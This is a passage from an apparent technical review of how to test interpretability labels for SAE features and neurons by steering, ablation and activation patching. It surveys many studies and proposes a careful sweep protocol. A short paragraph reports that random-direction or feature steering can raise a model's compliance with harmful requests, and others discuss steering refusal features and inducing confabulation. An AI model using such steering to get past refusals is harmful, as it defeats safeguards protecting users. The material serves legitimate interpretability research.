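Several units can also respond to one concept while only one of them controls it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search an SAE for features that represent Portuguese. Many of the features they submitted were strongly active on Portuguese and not on other text. Agents based on three language models found feature 41424, and steering with it turned the answers into fluent Portuguese. Steering with the features chosen by agents based on four other models produced no Portuguese on any of six test prompts, from an arithmetic problem to a poem. All of these features could have been labeled "Portuguese text".

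### Input scores and output scores

To find out how common such cases are, Arad and colleagues randomly sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. For each feature, they multiplied the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. This technique, the logit lens, indicates which tokens the direction would promote if the later layers had no effect.

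The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they steered with the feature at high strength on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the token from the list that then ranked highest. With $p$ as its probability, $r$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, they computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

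with and without steering. The output score is the difference between the two values. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and the "hair" feature has 0 and 0.81.

Most features resembled one of these two. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those often promoted a word that goes with the expected one. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

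This separation follows partly from the definitions. The input score measures whether a feature's direction promotes the same tokens that activate the feature. A feature that is active just before the word "hair" and makes "hair" more likely gets an input score of zero, although "the word 'hair' comes next" would describe both its activations and its effect. In a model that predicts the next token, a useful late feature should usually be active on one word and promote another. The result is therefore compatible with accurate labels for late features, but it is evidence against the common shortcut of labeling a unit with the tokens that activate it and expecting steering to make the model write those tokens.

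Choosing features by their output score improves steering. On AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges steered answers, features in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model averaged 0.293 without selection and 0.546 after Arad and colleagues removed those with output scores below 0.1, a gain of 86%. In layer 31, the average rose 21%, from 0.387 to 0.470. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with the lower scores that AxBench originally reported for SAEs. The filtered averages leave out concepts whose features scored below the cutoff, so they don't measure how well SAEs would steer toward an arbitrary concept.

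### Neuron labels under activation patching

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons with activation patching. They picked six concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the labels, including numbers, verbs, locations and names of people, and wrote two tasks for each. One of the location tasks was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They used only words for which the model gave the right answer, at least 30 per task, and paired the prompts at random to get 256 pairs of base and source prompts. If neurons labelled for locations encode the country, replacing their activations on the Canada prompt (the base) with those from a prompt about France (the source) should change the output from "Ottawa" to "Paris". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in which the output changes as predicted.

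They patched many neurons at once, starting with the 1% of a layer's neurons whose labels matched the concept with the highest confidence and increasing to the whole layer. They compared this with patching random neurons and with patching the neurons whose activations correlated best with the concept's words in the test prompts.

Neurons chosen by their labels had about the same effect as an equal number chosen at random. Those chosen by labels about numbers did better than random, but still far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best correlation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. GPT-4's labels would therefore be almost no help to someone trying to edit what the model knows about capitals.

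Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron worked, and in the middle and later layers they had to patch several consecutive layers together. One could defend the labels by arguing that information about a concept is spread over too many neurons for any small group to change the answer, but that doesn't explain why neurons chosen by correlation had much larger effects than the same number chosen by label. A better defence is that the correlation method was tuned to the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its labels for text in general. Even so, if the labels capture anything about a neuron's role in these tasks, choosing neurons by label should work better than choosing them at random.

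GPT-4's labels were meant to predict activations, and patching also tests more than that. Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons labelled "numerical values" could have different functions. One might detect a number in the first layer while the other compares two numbers in a later layer, so a task may test the wrong function. They regard one task that works as strong evidence for a label, while each task that fails only reduces confidence in it.

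### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Steering with SAE features became widely known through a feature that made Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested such effects quantitatively. Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues chose 29 features with labels about social bias or political ideology. They steered with each feature and recorded the model's answers to two tests of general knowledge, a benchmark that measures nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They based their main conclusions on steering factors between −5 and 5, because the model's general-knowledge scores fell sharply at stronger settings.

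Some effects matched the features' labels. From one end of the steering range to the other, the feature "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and "left-wing political ideologies" reduced it by 47%. But the first feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Similarly, "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although discussions of age don't necessarily activate this feature.

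The gender feature also shows why the prediction should be made before steering. Amplifying "awareness" of bias could plausibly make a model less biased or more preoccupied with gender. Here the bias score rose. According to the post, the automatic labels capture the topic of the activating texts but not the direction of the feature's effect, so either outcome could have been taken as confirmation of the label.

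It is less clear whether the immigration result counts against the label. The pro-life feature might stand for a broader conservative outlook, in which case the label is too narrow. Or it might stand only for opposition to abortion, and the model might infer the rest because people who oppose abortion often hold other conservative views. Preliminary experiments by Anthropic give the second explanation some support, because changing the model's stance with a written instruction had comparable side effects. We know what an instruction about abortion means, so if it also shifts the model's stance on immigration, a similar shift from steering doesn't prove that the feature stands for something broader.

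Multiple-choice answers can also make a weak effect look meaningful. Amplifying "political neutrality and independence" raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the post interprets as neutrality. A model that ignored the question and picked one of two options at random would also reach 50%. The tests of general knowledge make severe damage unlikely at these strengths, but they don't show whether the model's answers to this kind of question are balanced or random. Steering applied to the question as well as the answer, so some of the changes may come from how the model processed the question.

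The features labeled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" worked better. Both lowered all nine bias scores, and the second did so without reducing accuracy. These results don't make the general method reliable, because nothing in the labels indicated in advance that these two features would have few side effects and the gender feature would not.

### Label scores and steering scores across 90 SAEs

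If features with accurate labels were also better for steering, a researcher could choose an SAE by its label scores without testing steering. To check this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They computed each SAE's average steering score and its average label score, which they measured by detection on held-out text.

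For the steering score, they steered with 100 features per SAE, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it contained the concept $C$, followed the instruction $I$ and was fluent $F$. The score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero and is otherwise at least 1. Average scores were between 0.13 and 0.17, depending on the language model. If the ratings were combined answer by answer, at most about one steered answer in six passed all three criteria.

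The link between the quality of an SAE's labels and how well it steers was weak. Wang and colleagues measured it with Kendall's coefficient, which compares the number of SAE pairs ranked in the same order on both scores with the number ranked in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298, which means that, leaving ties aside, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54, and close to zero or negative among the least sparse.

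Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The steering scores rose, and the coefficient fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. This selection method uses no labels, and it produced better steering than the output score of Arad and colleagues, by 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models. The 52.52% in the abstract is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected features. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from that choice.

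These coefficients compare averages for whole SAEs. By this measure, an SAE with better labels is only slightly more likely to be good for steering. The coefficients don't measure whether, within one SAE, a feature with an accurate label steers better than one with a poor label. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular label would need that comparison.

### A feature for known entities in Qwen

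A case from a recent model combines several of these problems. Earlier work on a small Gemma model had found SAE features that separate people, films and cities the model knows about from those it doesn't, and steering with them changed whether the model refused to answer. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B. Researchers hope such features can improve a model's calibration, so that it answers when it knows something and declines when it doesn't.

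The best single feature, in layer 31, reached an AUROC of 0.814, meaning that a random known entity had an 81.4% chance of activating it more than a random unknown one. Guessing would give 0.5. A simple linear probe on the next layer reached 0.887, and a detector based on the average difference between the two groups of activations reached 0.859. The 95% intervals for the feature (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, and Vicentino treats the detectors as statistically indistinguishable. By this measure, "known entity" is a fair label for what the feature responds to, though the SAE detects known entities no better than a simpler method does.

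Steering with the feature had no effect on refusal calibration. Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of ablating 200 random features. Taken alone, that result suggests that a small set of features controls when the model declines to answer.

However, when Claude judged the answers for correctness, the share of wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77% after the ablation, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The remaining responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The model was answering more often, and the additional answers were false. Vicentino calls this induced confabulation and concludes that the ablation affects a mechanism for hallucination and does not improve calibration.

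Counting refusals could not have revealed this, because a model that refuses less often to answer questions about known entities looks better calibrated whether its answers are true or invented. The comparison with random features didn't reveal it either, because it showed only that these 200 features affect the outcome, not that the outcome is the desired one.

Accuracy was also oddly low before any intervention, with the model answering correctly in only 8% of cases about entities that counted as known. Either the questions asked for obscure details, or "known" meant little more than familiar. In both cases there were few correct answers to preserve, and a fairer test of calibration would use entities about which the model usually answers correctly.

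### A driving model in which response and effect agree somewhat

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They trained SAEs on a model that plans a car's path for the next five seconds from one camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how each feature's activation changed. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured how much this increased braking in the planned path. If a feature becomes more active when a red light appears, amplifying it should make the car brake.

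Gagvani and colleagues describe the alignment as consistently positive. Braking changed in the direction suggested by the feature's response to the edited image in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.172, which explains about 3% of the variation. These features were also among the most responsive to each edit, where agreement should be easiest to find. The researchers are more cautious in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that some visually responsive features don't have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

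A second comparison covers 270 features and doesn't depend on edited images. For each feature, Gagvani and colleagues calculated how its activation on ordinary scenes correlates with a property of the planned path, then measured how that property changed when they amplified the feature.

| Property of the plan | Same direction | Correlation across features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 | 0.349 |
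| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 | 0.368 |
| Lead of the chosen path over the next best | 58.1% | 0.233 | 0.283 |
| Spread of the proposed paths | 61.5% | 0.231 | 0.352 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 | −0.025 |

The 0.686 for sideways displacement is much higher than any figure reported above for language models, but the rank correlation is about half as large. A few features with strong effects probably account for much of the agreement. For curvature, predictions from a feature's activations would have been wrong more often than right.

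Steering a single feature could still have a very reliable effect. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was most active. The feature belongs to a group that is active together, and the scenes that activate this group most show fast driving on a straight road, with less braking than average. A label based on those scenes would probably have described fast driving, even though this was the best feature for making the car brake.

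The limited agreement may be partly due to the set-up. Gagvani and colleagues steered at the last of four transformer blocks, just before the model computes its paths, so little later computation could alter the effect. They chose scenes in which the feature was already active and raised it by no more than twice its typical variation. Braking is also continuous, so even a slight effect can be measured, whereas a model that becomes slightly less likely to refuse a question may still refuse it. The prediction was only about whether braking would increase or decrease, which is far easier to get right than a prediction about which words will appear.

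*AudioSAE* (2026) reports using steering to reduce a known fault in the speech recogniser Whisper, which sometimes transcribes speech where there is none. Moderate steering with 100 features cut these false positives from 37% to 11%, while the error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Stronger steering severely impaired the recognition of real speech. Both the intended effect and the damage were again easy to measure, but steering with 100 features at once provides little evidence about whether any one feature's label is correct.

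### When a missing effect does not refute the label

A null result counts against a label only if the effect would have been visible had the label been right. Suppose three units each add 2 to the score of "minutes" after "bake for 25", and the only competing word has a score of zero. The label "a unit of measurement comes next" is correct for all three units.

| Units ablated | Score of "minutes" | Probability of "minutes" |
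|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% |

Ablating one unit lowers the word's probability by less than two percentage points, partly because the other two units still support the word, so the small drop doesn't show that the unit does nothing. Ablating units with similar labels together would reveal this redundancy, although ablating more units is also more likely to damage something else.

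The other reason is that the word already has a probability of 99.8%, which can't rise much, so amplifying the unit would appear to have no effect either. Measuring the score instead of the probability helps, because each unit lowers the score by the same 2 points however many others are active. Using prompts for which no word is close to certain also helps. The same problem can occur at the bottom of the range. If a model never refuses a certain kind of question, suppressing a refusal feature can't reduce refusals on those questions, even if the feature's label is correct.

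Later parts of the model may also compensate for an ablation. A unit in a later layer might become active only when "minutes" loses its strong support. The output would then stay the same even though the ablated unit is normally responsible for it. To check for this, a researcher can record the later units' activations in a normal run and hold them at those values during the ablation. If the effect appears only when they are held fixed, the model was compensating. Steering is less prone to this problem when it adds something that was absent, though later layers can counteract an addition too.

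Averaging across prompts can produce another kind of false null. A unit that makes a word 10 percentage points more likely on half of the prompts and 10 points less likely on the other half has an average effect of zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute to the output coherently without promoting the same tokens in every context. A unit that makes the model repeat a name from earlier in the text would promote "Anna" in one story and "Boris" in another, and a test that tracks a fixed list of words would miss it. The remedy is to look at the change on each prompt before averaging.

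A clear average can also hide irregular individual responses. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, the average size of the effect grew with steering strength, but the effect grew at every step in only 51.8% of 8,256 combinations of feature and question. The share was not much lower, at 46.6%, for randomly chosen active features. Researchers therefore need a separate test of how the response changes with strength and how it compares with the response to random directions.

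A null result is more convincing when the same prompts and measurements have detected an effect of the expected kind. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, feature 41424 turned the answers into Portuguese on prompts where other features had no effect, so neither the prompts nor the measure can explain those failures. In Qwen, ablating 200 features changed the model's tendency to answer on those questions, so the questions are a less likely explanation for the single feature's lack of effect. But one feature among the 200 may still contribute to a result that it cannot produce alone.

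## Testing a range of steering strengths against random directions

The choice of steering coefficient can decide whether a unit's label seems to hold. Suppose a unit carries the label "a unit of measurement comes next". After the words "The box holds 40", the scores without steering are 3 for "books", 0 for "grams" and −4 for "calibration", which isn't a unit of measurement. Each step of the coefficient raises the score of "grams" by 2 and the score of "calibration" by 3, and leaves the score of "books" unchanged.

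| Coefficient | "books" | "grams" | "calibration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The label seems confirmed at a coefficient of 2, but at 6 the model writes "calibration" almost nine times out of ten, so a researcher who tries only one of these strengths will miss the other result.

Most words behave like "grams" in this example. If $m_v$ is the amount by which one step raises the score of word $v$, and $p_v$ is the word's probability, then

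$$\frac{dp_v}{dc} = p_v\,(m_v - \bar m), \qquad \bar m = \sum_u p_u m_u$$

A word gains probability only while its score rises faster than the average $\bar m$. That average keeps growing, because steering moves probability toward the words whose scores rise fastest. Every word except those with the fastest-rising and slowest-rising scores therefore has a single peak in probability at some coefficient. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified language model and report supporting experiments on eleven real ones. In their model, words in the target concept peak later than other words, and the position of the peak depends on the prompt.

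The right strength also differs between features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest coefficient at which each of 100 refusal-related features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The coefficient was 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one. The other 12 had too little effect at any strength up to 20. Testing only at 2 would have missed the 65 features that work at a higher strength.

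Increasing the steering strength can change the kind of effect as well as its size. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector for eagerness to use tools made the model perform worse at intermediate strengths and produced a new, stable behavior at high ones.

### Three models and a grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied how well a label holds up across a full range of steering strengths. They used the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE for one layer of each. They used twenty prompts to invite the model to talk about itself ("what fascinates you?") and twenty to request practical instructions, such as recipes. They then listed nouns that were common in the introspective answers and almost absent from the practical ones. The list for Qwen has eight: consciousness, emotion, existence, experience, meaning,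 philosophy, reality and understanding.

They sorted the answers into three pools: introspective answers with a word from the list (A), introspective answers without one (B) and practical answers (C). For each feature, they calculated how much higher its average activation was in pool A than in pool B, and how much higher it was in A than in C. With $z_{AB}$ and $z_{AC}$ as these two differences, put on a common scale across all features, they ranked the features by

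$$s = \frac{z_{AB} + z_{AC}}{2}$$

They picked features from the top 50 that had distinct labels. They based the labels on the top-activating answers in pool A instead of a broad corpus, which might have led to different labels.

The steering runs form a grid. The rows are three conditions (one feature, several features together, and a random direction), and the columns are the steering coefficients. The usual check of a label covers one cell of this grid, because it steers one feature at one strength.

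### The disclaimer feature in Qwen

One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top-activating answers typically open with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it on eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected twelve answers per question at each coefficient. Lexical diversity in the table is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to the unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if that share is at least 0.60 and no five-word sequence occurs twice.

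| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Lexical diversity | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Suppressing the feature at −1000 removes nearly all disclaimers, as the label predicts. The label also predicts that amplifying the feature will keep disclaimers at least as common, but at +500 they fall to 34.4%. The model instead describes itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and words typical of introspection rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. A researcher who only suppressed the feature would miss this evidence against the label.

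The loss of disclaimers at +500 is well supported, since it recurred on eight other prompts, where the disclaimer rate fell from 23% to 2%. The evidence for a contemplative voice as the feature's second meaning is weaker, because only 12 of 96 answers were intact and the rest tended to repeat phrases about pondering the nature of things. At +1000 no answer was intact, so the complete absence of disclaimers there is little evidence of what the feature represents.

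The label was also debatable. Two runs of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, given only four of the feature's most activating answers, both produced labels about introspective reflection, with no mention of disclaimers. A contemplative voice would be unsurprising when amplifying a feature with such a label.

### A new voice, a steady response and a breakdown

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen regard a Gemma feature as their clean case. Its label combines AI self-disclaimers with comparisons between AI and humans. They steered with it on three introspective prompts and collected 36 answers at each steering coefficient.

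| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that speak as "we" |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% |

At −200, every answer is written as "we", and the text is still good, with a lexical diversity of 0.98 and 88.9% of answers intact. Nothing in the Gemma label suggests this effect, but the label is better described as incomplete than as wrong, because the results don't contradict it the way the Qwen results contradict that feature's label. Suppression makes disclaimers steadily rarer, as the label implies. At −200, 61.1% of answers still contain one, so "we" mostly appears alongside disclaimers rather than replacing them. Amplification makes disclaimers rarer only at +400, where lexical diversity has fallen to 0.51.

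Results for two more Qwen features make such curves easier to interpret. The table shows how often answers to six prompts, three of them practical, contained a word from the philosophy list, and how often a standard detector flagged the answers as broken.

| Coefficient | "humans creating art": philosophy words | "humans creating art": broken | "metaphysical questions": philosophy words | "metaphysical questions": broken |
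|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 1.4% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| +500 | 98.6% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| +1000 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 88.9% |

Steering with the "humans creating art" feature produces more philosophy words as the coefficient rises, until a small decline at the end. With the "metaphysical questions" feature, philosophy words almost vanish at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength are word loops or jumbled tokens, which contain few meaningful words of any kind. A drop at high strength therefore counts against a label only if the text is still coherent.

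### How to tell whether text is coherent

The standard detector flags an answer that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row or contains 21 identical characters in a row. An answer that repeats a sentence of ten different words five times passes all three rules, because no word directly follows itself. Qwen often produced this kind of repetition. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three features together at +500, the detector flagged none of the answers to the practical prompts, even though lexical diversity was 0.35 of its normal level and none of the answers was intact.

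Khan and colleagues used similar filters, excluding answers that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or contained very improbable text. A model that repeated a single refusal sentence would pass these filters, and their keyword search would probably count it as refusing.

Another common measure is how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, which researchers compute as

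$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

for an answer of $T$ tokens, given the prompt. A high value is supposed to indicate nonsense. But a repeated phrase is easy to predict, while a new voice is surprising by nature. Among Qwen's steered answers, disclaimers that had disintegrated into single words between commas scored 1.3 times the normal value, and the contemplative answers scored 6.8 times. A researcher who keeps only unsurprising text would keep the loops and throw out the change of voice.

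Lexical diversity also has a weakness, because a jumble of unrelated words is very diverse. Suppressing one set of features left diversity at 1.17 times its normal level, although the detector flagged 54.2% of the answers. The two measures need to be used together, and someone should also read a sample of the answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their threshold for intact answers by inspection and didn't check it against human ratings.

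### The screen of 50 features

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered all 50 top-ranked Qwen features at a range of strengths to see whether other labels missed a second voice, generating 12,000 answers. They set the criteria in advance. A feature counted if there was a steering coefficient at which the words typical of its top examples were at least 30 percentage points rarer than at their peak, fewer than 10% of answers were broken, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) was below twice its normal value.

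One feature met the criteria, and its answers were the disintegrated disclaimers. Of the rest, 38 responded steadily or hardly at all, and 11 broke down. The screen also missed the disclaimer feature, because its typical words become more common at +500 and its NLL is too high. We can't conclude from this screen that such cases are rare, since it missed the best-known one.

A second search was for any large change in vocabulary. Language models reviewed the ten most changed sets of answers that had passed a stricter loop detector and judged all ten degenerate, including one from the "humans creating art" feature. The main Qwen example, the disclaimer feature's answers at +500, ranked second by vocabulary change, so the models judged it degenerate too, unless the researchers left it out of the review.

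Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that Qwen's text deteriorates at the strengths that change its voice, and they don't estimate how common such labels are. They tested no coefficients between 0 and 500 in either direction, so their screen would have missed a coherent change at +250.

### Suppressing three features together

A feature can also seem unimportant because others make up for its absence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labeled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at −500, 4 of 12 recipes kept their layout but had placeholder text in place of real content. One began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave the main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

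Adding three directions is also a bigger push than adding one, even at the same coefficient. The cosine similarities between the three directions are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

A joint coefficient of −500 thus moves the residual stream about as far as −956 on a single feature. This difference in strength matters most for amplification, where it accounts for part of the combination's apparent effect. Steering all three features together at +500 put philosophy words into 32 of 36 practical answers. Steering the "philosophy-of-mind" feature alone put them into none of 45 answers at +500, but into 25 of 45 at +1000.

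This is clearer in the other models. In Gemma, steering three features together at +200 broke 58.3% of practical answers. Steering one of them alone broke none at +200 but 38.9% at +400, which is a slightly larger push than all three at +200. In Llama, suppressing three features broke 20.8% of answers and suppressing one at matched strength broke 12.5%. With 24 answers in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

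To check whether suppressing any three features would have the same effect on Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five other sets of three that were active on practical answers and whose sums were almost the same length as that of the original three. None of the 360 answers contained placeholder text. But by the standard detector, most of these sets broke more answers than the original three did, so the original three are unusual in the kind of damage they cause, not the amount.

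### Matching a random direction to a feature

Random directions show what a push of a given size does when it has no intended meaning. A fair comparison has to distort the residual stream equally, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen check with two numbers, the norm ratio and the cosine:

$$r = \frac{\lVert h + c\hat w\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{h\cdot(h + c\hat w)}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h + c\hat w\rVert}$$

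The norm ratio measures how much longer the stream becomes, and the cosine how far it turns. If $\hat w$ is perpendicular to $h$, both depend only on $k = |c|/\lVert h\rVert$, since $r = \sqrt{1+k^2}$ and $\cos\theta = 1/r$. For Qwen's answers, where $h$ averages about 840 in length, a coefficient of 1,000 gives $k = 1.19$, a norm ratio of 1.55 and a cosine of 0.64. In so many dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to $h$, so a researcher can usually match a feature's norm ratio and cosine by giving the random push the same length.

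This fails if the feature's direction has a positive cosine similarity with $h$. If that similarity is 0.3, the same coefficient gives a norm ratio of 1.77 and a cosine of 0.77. Rescaling a perpendicular direction can't reproduce both numbers, so the researcher needs random directions about as similar to $h$ as the feature's direction is.

For Qwen the match was close:

| Condition | Norm ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Broken | Lexical diversity |
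|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Philosophy-of-mind" feature at −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features at −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Steering with the three features produced placeholder text 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random directions. The real gap may be wider, because most of the six random-direction cases were false positives, such as "fiscal year (FY)". Steering strength therefore can't explain this kind of text.

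The abstract overstates the result for Qwen when it claims that features damage unrelated tasks where random directions of matching size do not. By the standard detector, the random directions broke twice as many answers, and they also reduced lexical diversity by a third. The search for placeholder text targets the same patterns that appear in the joint answers, such as "Vc." followed by a number, so it would miss other kinds of nonsense.

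The claim is better supported in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, amplifying the features jointly broke 58.3% of practical answers, while matched random directions broke 1.7%. In Llama, suppressing three features cut diversity to 0.30, while matched random directions left it at 0.90. Llama is the most useful case because its SAE was trained on the chat model itself. The Qwen and Gemma SAEs were trained on the base models, so some of their directions may fit the chat versions poorly.

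*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* also argues that coherence depends on the steering vector's direction as well as its size, but gives weaker evidence. At a multiplier of 3, a vector for deference made the model's output incoherent, while one for autonomy did not. The deference vector was 2.7 times as long, which could explain the difference.

### What random directions can and cannot rule out

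Steering in a random direction can itself change a model's behavior. *The Rogue Scalpel*, by Korznikov and colleagues, reports that it can raise the probability that a model complies with a harmful request from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with harmless SAE features had a comparable effect. So if a model becomes more compliant after someone amplifies a "deception" feature, this alone is no evidence for the label. The same group's sanity checks found a similar problem with editing. SAEs with partly random components scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

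Random directions rarely produce a particular behavior reliably, though. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering vectors built from contrasting examples against random directions at 109 settings. The steering vectors moved the target behavior by 0.124 on average, and random directions of the same length moved it by 0.001. As a stricter control than matching length, the study also chose random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. These also had almost no average effect on the target behavior.

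Beating random directions doesn't show that a label is specific. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for one task had an effect of 0.544 on Qwen, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. But a vector for a different task, rescaled to the same length, had an effect of 0.665. A researcher who compared the first vector only with random directions would have missed this. In Llama the vector for the other task had almost no effect, so the problem doesn't arise in every model. The steering vectors in this study were 26 to 77 times as long as the activation changes that normally occur in the two models, and they had no clear effect when shortened to that size.

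### A careful sweep

The study by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen is a preprint about three small models. It deals with a single type of behavior, and most of its results rest on six prompts, so it can't say how often other labels would fail. It does show what a sweep needs to include. For a unit labeled "a unit of measurement comes next", a careful tester could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the average length of the residual stream at the layer, and choose coefficients of both signs as fractions of it. The main effects in Qwen, Gemma and Llama appeared at 32%, 26% and 29% of that length, so several values should lie below 30%.
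2. Write down what the label predicts for each sign. Pick perhaps twenty prompts on which words for units of measurement could become more or less common, and twenty on which they should stay rare.
3. At every coefficient, check for loops, measure lexical diversity, and have someone who doesn't know the coefficient read a sample. Mark broken settings on the plot and leave them out of the test of the label.
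4. Compare all the vocabulary with that of unsteered answers, and not only the words that the label predicts. A search for disclaimers alone would not have found Gemma's "we".
5. Repeat the sweep with at least 20 random directions, matched in norm ratio and cosine, and with several unrelated features. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, plots its curves against a band of ten random vectors, which shows at once where an effect stands out.
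6. Steer with related features together, and divide the coefficient by the length of their summed directions so that the push stays the same size.

The label has passed a demanding test if amplification makes "grams" and "minutes" more likely, and suppression makes them less likely, at several strengths where the text stays intact and the controls have little effect. If this happens at only one strength, the tester should try strengths on either side of it before deciding. If the text breaks down before the probabilities of these words change, the sweep shows only how strongly the model can be steered, and the label is still untested.

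## How patching a direction can create a pathway the model does not use

Unlike steering, activation patching doesn't require a researcher to choose a coefficient, because a second text determines the size of the change. The label is usually a claim that a direction carries a variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. The evidence is that patching the direction changes the model's answer as the claim predicts. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use the direction when it runs normally.

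### The patch formula

Let $\mathrm{act}_A$ be the activations of some part of the model on a source text A, and $\mathrm{act}_B$ its activations on a base text B. Let $v$ be a direction of length one, with activation $p_A = v \cdot \mathrm{act}_A$ on the source and $p_B = v \cdot \mathrm{act}_B$ on the base. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

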